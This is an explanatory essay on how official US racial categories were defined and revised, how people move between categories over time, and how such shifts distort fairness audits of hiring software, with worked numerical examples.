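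In the mid-1970s, a committee of federal education officials drafted the directive that gave the US government a common list of races, which Omi later criticised. The drafters could not agree on where people from India belonged, and a trial version counted them as White. The Association of Indians in America lobbied for them to have minority status, and the final standard of 1977 placed them under "Asian or Pacific Islander".

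Under the standard, agencies were to classify a person of mixed ancestry by the category that best matched the person's "recognition in his community", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). Someone with a Black mother and a White father therefore had one official race, which depended more on how the community saw them than on how they saw themselves.

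### More than one race, from 1997

In the 1990s, parents of mixed children objected to forms that let people choose only one race. Project RACE, a campaign group co-founded by a mother in Georgia, wanted a "multiracial" box. The NAACP and other civil rights organisations opposed the box because it could reduce the official size of the groups they represented, and so reduce the evidence of discrimination against them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal statistical standards, rejected the box in 1997 but allowed people to tick as many races as they liked.

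OMB also split "Asian or Pacific Islander" after Native Hawaiians complained that figures for the much larger Asian population hid their own. It made self-identification the preferred way to record race in all federal data, except where observation was more practical.

Once people could choose more than one race, the five races and the census's extra option, "Some Other Race", allowed 2⁶ − 1 = 63 different answers. No audit can compare 63 groups, so someone has to combine them. In 2000 OMB advised civil rights agencies to count a person who ticked White and one minority race as a member of that minority, so a woman who ticks Black and White counts as Black. The employer report that New York City's auditors rely on puts her under "Two or More Races" instead.

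### How the employer form changed

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has collected the EEO-1 report since 1966. In a proposed rule from July 2026, the EEOC (2026) traces how the EEO-1 and related forms have defined race.

| Instructions from | What employers had to report |
|---|---|
| 1966 | Numbers of "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American" workers; no racial count of anyone else |
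| 1973–74 | On the forms for state and local governments and for schools, a new "White" category that included people from Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent |
| 1975 | "Spanish Surnamed Americans", defined as people of Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban or Spanish origin |
| 1978 | A category for every worker; "Hispanic" now explicitly covered Central and South Americans, and Southeast Asians moved to "Asian or Pacific Islander" |
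| 2005 | A new category, "Two or More Races", for people who are not Hispanic |

A Vietnamese employee could belong to no listed group in 1966, be counted as White on a school district's form in 1974, and be counted as Asian on a company's form in 1978. The 2005 instructions took effect in 2007, so employers began counting people of more than one race ten years after OMB changed the federal standard.

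The rules for assigning people to races also changed late. In 1966, the EEOC instructed employers to identify race by looking and did not encourage them to ask. Herbert Hammerman, then the agency's chief of reports, later said this was necessary to appease the NAACP. The EEOC did not make self-identification its preferred method until 2005. From 1970 to 2005, analysts who compared a company's workforce with the local population were often comparing managers' impressions with residents' own answers. The two sources could list the same person under different races in the same year if the person's appearance did not match their self-description.

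### The 2024 revision and its delays

The 1997 standard still asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, and many people found that neither question fitted them. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that Hispanic respondents and people of Middle Eastern and North African descent regularly ticked "Some Other Race". In an experiment alongside the 2010 census, the Census Bureau found that people were more likely to answer a single combined question than two separate ones.

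Arab American organisations had been asking for a category since the 1980s. They nearly got one in 2016, when officials proposed both a Middle Eastern or North African category and a combined race and ethnicity question. The first Trump administration dropped the plan, as the Brennan Center recounts, and the 2020 census used the old questions.

OMB adopted both changes in March 2024 (89 Fed. Reg. 22182). The revised standard has seven categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. All seven appear in one question, and people may tick several. By default, agencies must also collect more detailed origins, such as Lebanese or Jamaican. OMB (2024) acknowledged that racial and ethnic identities "continue to evolve", and set up a committee to review the categories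 regularly. It thus agreed with Omi that no version of the list would be final, but expected that regular reviews could keep it usable.

The standard remains in force, but few people have yet answered the new question. In September 2025, OMB gave agencies until March 2026 to submit their plans for adopting the standard (OMB, 2025). It then extended that deadline to 28 March 2027 (OMB, 2026). Agencies must bring their data collection into line by 28 September 2029, six months later than the original date, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*.

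In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) was preparing to use the combined question in both the 2030 census and the American Community Survey, a large continuous survey of households. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, it announced that the survey would keep the 1997 categories. Talking Points Memo had been told in April that the new question would go into the 2027 survey, and the Bureau did not explain the reversal to the outlet's reporter. Two weeks after the notice, the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, published a document attacking the 2024 standard as "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race". OMB did not answer when Talking Points Memo asked about the document, so the document's influence on the decision is unclear.

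### Two proposals to stop counting

Later in 2026, two agencies proposed to stop asking the question altogether. On 21 July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and its sister reports for unions, schools and governments, as Greene reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). In the proposed rule, the EEOC argues that the reports may breach the Constitution, may encourage employers to discriminate to balance their numbers, and cost too much. It also cites the history in the table above as evidence that the categories are "largely arbitrary".

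The agency could still demand records from an employer during an investigation, but the annual count, which covers roughly 50 million workers, would end. In its press release, the EEOC (2026) says more than two million employers must file, but the estimate in the proposed rule is 110,000 filers for the EEO-1. The smaller figure is more plausible, since the form applies only to companies with at least 100 workers and some smaller federal contractors.

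The census proposal followed on 10 September. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the census exists to divide House seats among the states and should be "colorblind". The proposed rule would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 form. It would also exclude most noncitizens without green cards from the count used to divide those seats.

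Federal statistics would still include race. The Census Bureau could keep asking about it in the American Community Survey or take it from other government records, as Contreras notes in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026). The Bureau already combines such records to work out people's race for some purposes, but it has not said whether they would replace the census answers. If they did, the government would again change its rule for assigning race, from what people report about themselves to what agencies have on file.

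An outside analysis of 52,424 comments on the census rule found that 86% opposed it, though people who write to a federal agency are not a random sample. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists 153 House Democrats among the opponents and 45 House Republicans among the supporters.

Both rules were still proposals on 12 November 2026, according to Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026). In early December, the timeline published by Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition that opposes the census rule, still showed no final version. The Bureau must send Congress the subjects of the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Employers must still file the EEO-1 until a final rule removes the requirement, but in July the EEOC had not opened the filing website, as the law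 firm Cozen O'Connor noted in *Is This the End?* (2026).

### How a federal list reaches an audit

Some audits take their list of races from a legal rule. OMB sets the standard, and the EEOC uses its definitions on the employer form. Federal contractors also use them when they analyse their own hiring for discrimination, according to JD Supra's *OMB Announced Finalized Overhaul to Federal Race & Ethnicity Data Collection Standards* (2024). New York City's rule on hiring software refers to whatever categories employers must report on the form. If the EEOC added "Middle Eastern or North African", auditors in New York would have to calculate an impact ratio for that group without any change to the city's rule, though companies would first have to ask applicants the new question. People who had ticked "White" in earlier years would still be counted as White, because the old data doesn't show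 which of them would have chosen the new box.

Other audits use the census as a benchmark. An auditor who has no data on applicants may compare the people a company hires with the people who live nearby:

representation ratio = group's share of those hired ÷ group's share of the population

This ratio can change even when the company's recruitment does not. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. Contreras reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. Suppose 5% of a company's recruits are multiracial and the auditor uses the national figures. The ratio is 5 ÷ 2.9 = 1.72 against the 2010 population, which makes the group look overrepresented, but 5 ÷ 10.2 = 0.49 against the 2020 population, which makes it look badly underrepresented. An impact ratio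 avoids this problem because it compares applicants only with other applicants.

Surveys depend on the census as well. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so statisticians weight the replies to match known population totals. If a group is 10% of the population but 8% of the respondents, each respondent from that group counts as 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 people. Hands Off Our Census (2026) warns that nearly every other survey takes its totals from the census. The American Community Survey could continue to ask about race after 2030, but its statisticians would have no new count to weight the replies to. They could update the 2020 figures using births, deaths and migration, but the errors would probably grow each year.

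Auditors also use census tables to guess race when nobody has recorded it. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask about race on applications for loans other than mortgages. Analysts have therefore turned to a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The Census Bureau has published the racial make-up of common surnames, and its local counts show where each group lives. Suppose a borrower has a surname whose bearers are 60% White and 40% Black, and lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that the borrower is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 73%.

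This method can return only the races in the tables. It classifies most people with a common Lebanese surname as White, because the census counted them that way. The tables also go out of date. If half of the Black residents moved away and nothing else changed, the correct probability would fall to 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 57%, but an auditor using the old counts would still calculate 73%. If the 2030 census had no race question, the Bureau could not use people's answers to update the surname tables or the full local counts. The American Community Survey would still provide local estimates, but these are unreliable for small neighbourhoods because they come from a sample.

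### A revised list and a list without a source

An auditor can often adjust for a revised list. After 1997, many states kept recording births and deaths under the old categories while the census used the new ones, so the National Center for Health Statistics produced "bridged" population estimates. Its statisticians used a health survey in which people who gave several races also named the one that described them best. From those answers they estimated how many multiracial people would have chosen each of the four older categories, which let them calculate birth and death rates using a single set of categories. An employer could do the same for a Middle Eastern or North African category by asking a sample of applicants both the old and new versions of the question.

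Bridging works because someone maintains the new list and collects data under it. If the EEOC abolishes the employer form, New York's rule will refer to categories that no employer has to report. The city could write its own list, or a court might interpret the rule as referring to the last list in force. In the meantime, auditors would probably keep using the seven familiar categories, because employers' software already contains them. Employers would also still have applicants' records, because separate federal guidelines on employee selection require them to keep demographic data. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, points out that the EEOC's proposal would not change those guidelines.

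The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, show how a list of races becomes outdated when nobody maintains it. They date from 1978 and still name five groups, put Asians and Pacific Islanders together, and have no category for people of more than one race. Ending the federal count of race could therefore make the categories in fairness audits more rigid, because auditors would no longer have the OMB committee that was meant to revise the list as identities changed.

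State governments might take over some of the work. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City require large employers to file similar reports, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of personnel. Each government could define its groups differently. A 2023 Illinois law already requires state agencies to count Middle Eastern and North African people separately, which the EEO-1 does not do. A company that hires in several states could then have to use several lists, and its auditor might have to report different groups for the same software.

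### Brazil's list

All of these American lists would misdescribe Brazil. Its census asks for a person's "colour or race" and offers five answers: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (yellow, meaning of East Asian descent) and *indígena* (indigenous). In 2022, 45.3% of Brazilians chose *parda*, which made it the largest group. The US census has had no comparable category since it dropped "mulatto".

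An auditor who wants to know how a system treats Black Brazilians has to decide whom to include. Only 10.2% of the population chose *preta*, but Black activists have long argued that *preta* and *parda* people face similar disadvantages and should count together as *negra*. A 2010 federal law on racial equality adopted that definition, under which 55.5% of Brazilians are Black. An audit in English could label either group "Black", though their selection rates could differ widely.

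Politics has also shaped Brazil's list. The military government left colour out of the 1970 census, and the question returned in 1980 after activists and researchers pressed for it. A household survey asked about colour in 1976, but there was no full national count by colour between 1960 and 1980. *Indígena* became an option only in 1991.

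## People who move between categories

People can move from one racial category to another while the list of categories stays the same. To measure this movement, researchers need at least two records of each person's race. Comparing a category's size at two dates is not enough, because the total stays the same if 10,000 people leave and another 10,000 join.

### Linked census records

Carolyn Liebler, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues matched the answers of 162 million people in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses. About 9.8 million of them (6.1%) had a different answer for race or Hispanic origin in 2010. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, a review, cites this figure to challenge the assumption that a person's race stays fixed for life. Answers changed far more in some groups than in others. Pew Research Center reported preliminary results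 in which two-thirds of people recorded only as Pacific Islander in 2000 gave the same answer in 2010, compared with one-third of people who had ticked several races.

In *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extended this work into the 2010s. They linked the 2010 census answers of 22.9 million adults to the same people's latest answers in the American Community Survey between 2010 and 2019. They sorted everyone into 14 categories that combined race with Hispanic origin.

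| Category in the 2010 census | Share in the same category later |
|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | more than 98% |
| Black, not Hispanic | 93% |
| Asian, not Hispanic | 86% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, not Hispanic | 66% |
| Multiracial, not Hispanic | at most 64% (36% became White) |
| White, Hispanic | 77% |
| Multiracial, Hispanic | at most 40% (41% became Hispanic White) |

Overall, 6.9% of people, or about 1.58 million, changed category. The rate is this low mainly because 17.5 million of the 22.9 million people started as non-Hispanic White, and fewer than 2% of those changed. That accounts for at most 350,000 of the changes, so at least 1.23 million of the other 5.4 million people changed category, or about 23%.

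Anders and colleagues also found slightly more movement overall than Liebler's team had, and clearly more among Asian respondents. Liebler's team found that 6% of Black and 9% of Asian respondents changed their answers between 2000 and 2010, while Anders and colleagues found 7% and 14%. One likely reason is that people answer a census and a survey differently. Answers differed even among people who filled in both forms in 2010, less than a year apart. Few of them can have rethought their race in that time, so part of the difference must come from the forms or from who in the household completed them. An auditor who combines labels from two sources will therefore find some mismatches, however short the interval.

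Smaller surveys have found similar rates. Anders and colleagues cite a comparison of four data sources in which between 5% and 12% of respondents changed category. Alexander Agadjanian, the political scientist who made the comparison, says in the Niskanen Center's *How our politics changes our racial views and identities* that 8% of Americans changed category between 2016 and 2020. People change category outside the United States too. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* describes a study of Indigenous Australians in which, five years later, about 10% had moved to a non-Indigenous category or left the question blank.

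### Race after prison or unemployment

Movement between racial categories matters more to an auditor if it is related to how people fare in life, and Saperstein and Penner (2012) argue that it is. They used a survey that has followed 12,686 young Americans since 1979. Interviewers recorded each respondent's race as White, Black or other in 17 different years, and respondents described their own race in 1979 and 2002. The race interviewers recorded changed at least once for more than 20% of respondents.

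Interviewers were less likely to record people as White, and more likely to record them as Black, if those people had been in prison, poor, unemployed for a long time or on welfare. This held among people whom interviewers had previously put in the same category. Prison was associated with about 28% lower odds of being recorded as White. Saperstein and Penner attribute these differences to stereotypes that link such experiences to being Black and affect how people see others and themselves. If they are right, inequality helps to create racial categories as well as resulting from them.

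An experiment by Saperstein, Penner and three colleagues supports part of this explanation. They showed people the same faces in either a business suit or a janitor's overalls, and the clothes affected which race people chose. Even when someone classified a face in overalls as White, their computer mouse had moved closer to the "Black" box before they clicked. The researchers chose the clothes, so recording errors cannot explain the result. But the experiment tested first impressions of photographs, so it does not show how often a real person's record changes.

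Richard Alba and two colleagues replied that the movement in the survey was concentrated among people who did not fit the categories. The interviewers had no "Hispanic" option. Saperstein and Penner (2016), in *Still Searching for a True Race?*, report that 87% of respondents with Hispanic origins had at least one inconsistent record, against 8% of everyone else. They doubt that a better list would have solved the problem, because interviewers' answers changed at a similar rate in another survey with more specific categories. That survey had no "Hispanic" option either, so this comparison does not answer the objection.

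### How random errors can look like movement

*Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?* (Hannon and DeFina, 2015) called for a new way of testing the claim. In 2016, Hannon, DeFina and Rory Kramer argued that simple recording errors could produce the same pattern even if nobody's race changed.

In a made-up example, 10,000 White workers have an unemployment rate of 10% and 10,000 Black workers have a rate of 20%. A clerk enters the wrong race for a random 2% of each group in the first year and makes no mistakes in the second.

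| Recorded as White in year 1 | Actually White | Actually Black | "Became" Black in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 980 | 40 | 40 of 1,020, or 3.9% |
| Employed | 8,820 | 160 | 160 of 8,980, or 1.8% |

Unemployed people seem twice as likely to move from White to Black, although nobody has moved. Black workers in the example are more often unemployed, so the unemployed people recorded as White include a larger share of Black workers whom the clerk misclassified. When the clerk corrects those mistakes, the corrections look like an effect of unemployment.

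Kramer, DeFina and Hannon ran a version of this test on the real survey. They assumed that everyone's race in 2002 had also been their race in 1979, switched the 1979 answer for a random 1.6% of people, and repeated this 100 times. The random errors produced effects as large as those Saperstein and Penner had reported.

In their reply, Saperstein and Penner objected that the test put errors only into the earlier record, when the later one must contain them too. They reran it 1,000 times with the same number of errors split between the two years. The table gives the results for people who identified as White. A negative number means lower odds of identifying as White in 2002, and a number further from zero means a stronger effect.

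| Experience | Real data | Random errors in 1979 only | Random errors in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployment | −0.41 | −0.59 | −0.28 |
| Poverty | −0.59 | −0.75 | −0.35 |
| Prison | −0.55 | −0.61 | −0.30 |
| Welfare | −0.07 | −0.41 | −0.20 |

With errors in both years, chance produced an unemployment effect as large as the observed one in only 4% of the runs. Saperstein and Penner conclude only that measurement error cannot be the whole explanation. Random mistakes alone account for between 55% and 68% of the effects of unemployment, poverty and prison in the table. For the race that interviewers recorded, random mistakes account for between 85% and 92% of all four effects on being classified as White. These shares are upper limits, because the simulation treats every inconsistency as a mistake.

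### What would tell them apart

Two records of a person's race are not enough to tell a mistake from a move between categories, but a longer series can help. If a clerk pressed the wrong key, the next record should return to the usual answer, whereas a move should last. Saperstein and Penner looked for single odd answers with two matching answers on either side, such as White, White, other, White, White. These made up about 22% of year-to-year changes, and leaving them out did not weaken the link between prison and being recorded as White. This check catches isolated mistakes but misses people whom different interviewers keep classifying differently.

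A stricter method compares each person only with themselves in other years, so lasting differences between people who go to prison and people who don't can't affect the results. With this method, the estimated effect of prison on identifying as White fell by almost half but remained statistically significant. The estimated effect on interviewers recording someone as White fell by about four-fifths and could have been due to chance. Saperstein and Penner say most of these models had too little data to detect small effects. Even so, the survey offers better evidence that prison changes how people identify than that it changes how interviewers classify them.

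Researchers could also record the race of the same people twice in one week, using the same form. Any disagreement between the two records would show how unreliable the records are, since nobody would have had time to move between categories. If records made ten years apart disagreed much more often, the increase would be evidence of real movement.

Saperstein and Penner's deeper objection to talk of measurement error is that it assumes each person has a true race, which a survey can get wrong as it might their height. An auditor can identify errors without settling whether people have a true race. If the audit assigns race by self-report, a record is wrong when it differs from the box the person would have ticked that day. A clerk's mistake is then an error under any theory of race, while a person who ticks a different box five years later has changed categories.

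People who change categories may also differ from those who stay. Among respondents who reported Hispanic origins in 1979, those who had been on welfare or unemployed for a long time were more likely to call themselves Hispanic in 2002. When more successful respondents stopped doing so, their success no longer counted towards the Hispanic average. This can partly explain why a group appears to make little progress.

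### The growth of the American Indian count

Movement between categories can greatly change a group's size over a generation. The census count of American Indians more than tripled between 1960 and 1990, growing about 4.3% a year to 1.96 million. Births alone do not explain the increase. Even 2.5% a year, which would be very fast growth from births, would have brought the count to only about 1.16 million, some 800,000 lower. Pew Research Center notes that immigration does not account for the growth either.

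Some of these people may never have changed how they identified. Self-identification was only beginning to replace enumerators' judgements in 1960, so a man who had always thought of himself as American Indian, but whom an enumerator had recorded as White, would have joined the count when he filled in his own form. That switch was largely over by 1970, so the later growth is better evidence that people were changing their answers.

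The total also doesn't show how many people left the American Indian category. In *Dynamics of Race*, Liebler, Bhaskar and Rastogi (2014) used linked records to distinguish people who joined the category between 2000 and 2010 from those who left or stayed. In the published version, using 3.1 million linked census records, Liebler, Bhaskar and Porter (2016) found considerable change, especially among people who were also Hispanic or of another race. They warn that their data are not nationally representative. Still, an auditor who compared American Indian outcomes in 2000 and 2010 would have been comparing partly different groups of people, and births and deaths would explain only some of the difference.

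### The multiracial boom of 2020

The multiracial share of the population jumped to 10.2% in 2020, but most of that increase did not come from people moving between categories. Starr and Pao (2024) point out in *The Multiracial Complication* that the American Community Survey had put the share at 3.4% as recently as 2019.

In 2020, the Census Bureau began asking people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins as well, and began using a computer program to revise their race based on those origins. If someone ticked only "White" and wrote "Argentina", the program added "Some Other Race" and counted them as multiracial. If they wrote "South Africa" instead, it counted them as both White and Black.

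The multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and by much less among younger people. If the increase had come from more mixed children being born or from changing attitudes, it should have been greatest among the young. Hispanic Americans account for most of the increase, with the number whom the Bureau classified as multiracial rising from 3.0 million to 20.3 million. The Bureau has not published what the 2020 count would have been under the old method, so Starr and Pao estimated the new method's effect indirectly, by comparing surveys from 2019 and 2021.

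Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The “Rise” of Multiracials?*, used a better comparison, the Current Population Survey. This large government survey kept its questions, made only minor changes to how it processed the answers, and showed no similar jump. They also recoded the American Community Survey to undo the new procedure as far as they could, and estimated that the procedure had doubled the multiracial share of the whole population and multiplied the share among Hispanics by seven. Some slow growth remained after this correction, because younger generations are more often multiracial than older ones.

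Anders and colleagues could follow individuals across the change. In their linked sample, the number of Hispanic multiracial people increased fortyfold between 2010 and 2020, and about 80% of the 2020 group had been Hispanic White in 2010. A researcher who did not know about the new procedure would take this for a mass change of identity. *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, a 2025 study, may contain this kind of mistake. It uses data up to 2021 and treats growth in a racial category within an ageing group of immigrants as a sign that people have changed identity. The largest growth it reports is in people who are White and "other race", the combination that the Bureau's program created.

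The procedure also affected local figures. In New York City the multiracial count doubled to nearly 300,000 while the Black count fell by 84,400. The NYC Population Division's *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023) attributes the multiracial increase partly to the new questionnaire and partly to real demographic change. An auditor using the city's census figures as a benchmark would need to know how much of the change was real, but the published counts do not show this.

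### Which groups are stable enough for a yearly audit

A hiring audit in New York usually covers applicants from about a year, most of whom gave their race once, when they applied. The auditor needs to know whether they would give the same answer if asked again a few months later. The census studies did not measure this directly, but they cover longer periods and include differences between forms, so their rates probably overstate how many people would change their answer on the same form within a year.

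"White" and "Black" are stable enough for a fairness audit. Fewer than 2% of White respondents and about 7% of Black respondents changed category over up to nine years. "Asian" is probably stable enough if every label comes from the same form, though 14% changed in the linked data. "Hispanic" is more stable in an audit than it appears in the table of linked records, because under New York's categories a person who moves from Hispanic multiracial to Hispanic White stays in the same group. Liebler's team found that 13% of Hispanic people changed their answer about Hispanic origin over ten years.

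The categories "Native American", "Pacific Islander" and "Two or More Races" are much less reliable. In the linked records, a third or more of the people in these groups gave a different answer later. These groups are also usually the smallest in an audit. If a third of the 41 Native American applicants in New York City's worked example would choose a different category on another form, the auditor could not be sure how to classify about 14 of them.

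Young applicants may change categories more often than any of these figures suggest. Anders and colleagues studied only people who were at least 25 in 2010, and Liebler's team found that children's records changed more often than adults'. Records also changed more often for people with lower incomes and less education. Auditors of hiring software should therefore expect more movement among applicants for entry-level jobs than among applicants for senior ones.

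Even the stable groups become less stable when an organisation assigns race in more than one way. *Diversity-in-a-dish*, a 2026 paper on stem-cell research, notes that medical staff may assign a patient's race from appearance, name or accent instead of asking. Robert Hahn's work showed that the race recorded on infants' death certificates can disagree badly with the race recorded at birth. If an employer asks some applicants for their race and lets recruiters guess it for the others, two applicants who would tick the same box can end up in different groups.

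## What a fairness metric shows when categories change

An audit's result can change when applicants move to a different racial group, even if the system treats everyone as before. In an invented example, an employer's hiring tool screens 1,000 people, who describe themselves on a form as White or Hispanic. It selects 300 of the 600 applicants labelled White (50%) and 152 of the 400 labelled Hispanic (38%). The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, just under the four-fifths threshold.

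### New labels, same decisions

Suppose 100 of the Hispanic applicants now call themselves White, and the auditor repeats the calculation. The tool's decisions don't change, and the total selected is still 452. The new ratio depends on how many of those 100 people the tool selected.

| Selected among the 100 who moved | White rate | Hispanic rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has moved yet | 300 of 600, or 50.0% | 152 of 400, or 38.0% | 0.76 |
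| 50 | 350 of 700, or 50.0% | 102 of 300, or 34.0% | 0.68 |
| 38 | 338 of 700, or 48.3% | 114 of 300, or 38.0% | 0.79 |
| 26 | 326 of 700, or 46.6% | 126 of 300, or 42.0% | 0.90 |

If the tool had selected 50 of the 100 people who moved, the White rate would stay at 50%, but the Hispanic rate would fall because the group would lose people selected at a higher rate than its average. If the tool had selected only 26 of them, the Hispanic rate would rise because the people leaving were selected at a lower rate than the group's average, and adding them to the White group would lower the White rate. The ratio of the two rates would stay at about 0.76 if the tool had selected 41 of them. With 36 or fewer selected, the tool would pass the four-fifths test it had failed.

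Both groups can also appear to do worse at once. If the tool had selected 45 of the 100, the White rate would fall to 49.3% and the Hispanic rate to 35.7%, although nobody lost a job. Both rates would fall because the people who moved were selected at a higher rate than the group they left and a lower rate than the group they joined.

The ratio for Hispanic Americans seems more likely to fall than to rise, because the people who stopped calling themselves Hispanic in the survey that Saperstein and Penner used tended to be better off. An auditor who did not know this could conclude that the tool had become more biased.

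An auditor should expect far less than a quarter of the group to move in one year. At the rate that Liebler's team found for Hispanic origin, 13% of the invented Hispanic applicants (52 people) would move in ten years. If the tool had selected half of them, the ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.72. Movement at this rate would matter in a comparison across a decade, but probably not in a comparison with last year's audit.

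### A group inside the White category

Now suppose that 60 of the original 600 White applicants are Middle Eastern. The tool selected 18 of them (30%) and 282 of the other 540 (52.2%). The old list combines the two rates into one:

(60/600) × 30% + (540/600) × 52.2% = 50%

An auditor who uses the old list sees only the 50%. That figure would be the same if the tool had rejected all 60 Middle Eastern applicants, as long as it still selected 300 people from the whole White category. With a separate Middle Eastern category, the auditor would calculate an impact ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.522 = 0.57. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in a thousand audits.

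The new category also changes the result for Hispanic applicants, even though their labels and treatment stay the same. The remaining White applicants have a higher selection rate than the old White category did, so the Hispanic ratio falls from 0.76 to 0.38 ÷ 0.522 = 0.73. An auditor who compares audits from before and after a change to the list of categories has to recalculate the figures for every group, including groups whose labels did not change.

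Hospital records show that broad racial categories hide differences within them. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital where patients could describe themselves as "Asian" or use a more specific term such as "Chinese". They divided the patients into four broad groups and 26 narrower ones, then tested five scores that predict whether a patient will need admission, will die or need intensive care, or will come back within three days.

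Movva and colleagues compared how much the accuracy of the three machine-learning scores varied between the broad groups and within them. They made 12 comparisons, using four measures of accuracy for each of the three outcomes. In nine of the 12, accuracy varied more within the broad groups than between them, sometimes more than twice as much. An audit that reported only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian results would have missed the variation within those groups.

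Brazilian patients resemble the invented Middle Eastern applicants because the study categorized them as White. On one measure, the scores worked less well for Brazilians than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Brazilians were also admitted to hospital less often, and the admission model missed a larger share of those who needed a bed.

Some of this variation reflects differences between patients. Three of the four measures depended partly on how common an outcome was in each group, so a score could look worse for Brazilians only because fewer of them needed admission. The fourth measure did not depend on how common the outcome was, but it still differed significantly between some groups. Small samples do not explain the result either, because when the researchers shrank the broad groups to about the size of the narrow ones, the same nine comparisons came out the same way.

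The finding shows how groups differ more than how many patients those differences affect. Within the Hispanic category, the calculation gave 250 Cuban patients as much weight as 4,169 Puerto Rican patients. In 92% of White patients' visits, the record contained only the broad category, so the study could not look for differences among most White patients. The study also covers only one hospital, and a different city would have different groups.

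### When treatment gets worse

A fixed category is most useful when the people in it stay the same and their treatment changes. Suppose a hostile political campaign makes managers less willing to hire Hispanic applicants, and the vendor retrains the invented tool on those managers' decisions. The next year, 600 White and 400 Hispanic people apply, with the same qualifications as before. The tool selects 300 White and 120 Hispanic applicants, so the Hispanic selection rate falls to 30% and the impact ratio to 0.60. The lower ratio reflects a change in the meaning of the category, in Omi and Winant's sense.

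An auditor cannot identify the cause from the ratio alone. If 100 Hispanic applicants had moved to the White category in the first year and the tool had selected 60 of them, the ratio would also have been 0.60. In the invented case, the auditor could distinguish the two causes by counting everyone selected, since the total falls from 452 to 420 only if the tool has become harsher. A real employer receives different applicants every year, so the total would be weak evidence of the cause.

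Fairness metrics also differ in which changes of meaning affect them. Suppose 375 of the White applicants and 190 of the Hispanic applicants are suitable for the job, and the tool selects 80% of the suitable people in each group and nobody else. It then selects 300 White and 152 Hispanic applicants, as in the original example. Schools in Hispanic neighbourhoods then lose funding, and a few years later only 150 of 400 Hispanic applicants are suitable. The unchanged tool selects 120 of them.

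The impact ratio falls to 0.60 again, but the tool still selects 80% of suitable applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, which compares only suitable applicants. An auditor who relies on equal opportunity would miss the group's worsening position, while one who relies on the impact ratio would see it but might wrongly blame the tool. Neither metric changes if people insult Hispanic applicants more often without affecting who is suitable or selected.

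### What wrong labels do to a gap

In the cases so far, people changed the group they say they belong to. A separate problem is that the record can be wrong because a clerk ticked the wrong box or an analyst guessed. If these errors are random, a simple formula describes their effect.

Let *p*₁ be the true selection rate for White applicants and *p*₂ the true rate for Hispanic applicants. Among the people labelled White, a share *e*₁ are really Hispanic. Among the people labelled Hispanic, a share *e*₂ are really White. If the tool's decisions depend only on a person's true group, the auditor will observe these rates:

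- labelled White: (1 − *e*₁)*p*₁ + *e*₁*p*₂
- labelled Hispanic: (1 − *e*₂)*p*₂ + *e*₂*p*₁

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

observed gap = (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove this result for gaps in selection rates and for equal opportunity. For equal opportunity, the auditor needs the shares of wrong labels only among suitable applicants. They wanted to train fair systems on unreliable labels, such as answers from survey respondents who hide their group for fear of discrimination. An auditor can use the same result to work out how far random errors will shrink a gap.

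In the invented example, suppose a clerk swaps the labels of 50 typical White applicants and 50 typical Hispanic applicants. The tool had selected 25 of these White applicants and 19 of these Hispanic applicants. The auditor now finds that the tool selected 294 of the 600 applicants labelled White (49%) and 158 of the 400 labelled Hispanic (39.5%). The formula gives the same gap. With *e*₁ = 50/600 and *e*₂ = 50/400, the factor is 0.79, which reduces the true gap of 12 percentage points to 9.5. The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.81, so the tool passes the four-fifths test because of the clerk's mistakes.

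Such errors affect small groups most, because the same number of wrong labels makes up a larger share of the group. The clerk wrongly labelled 50 people White and 50 Hispanic, which is 8% of the people labelled White and 12.5% of those labelled Hispanic. The observed gap disappears if the two shares add up to 100%, and reverses if they add up to more, so that the disadvantaged group seems to do better.

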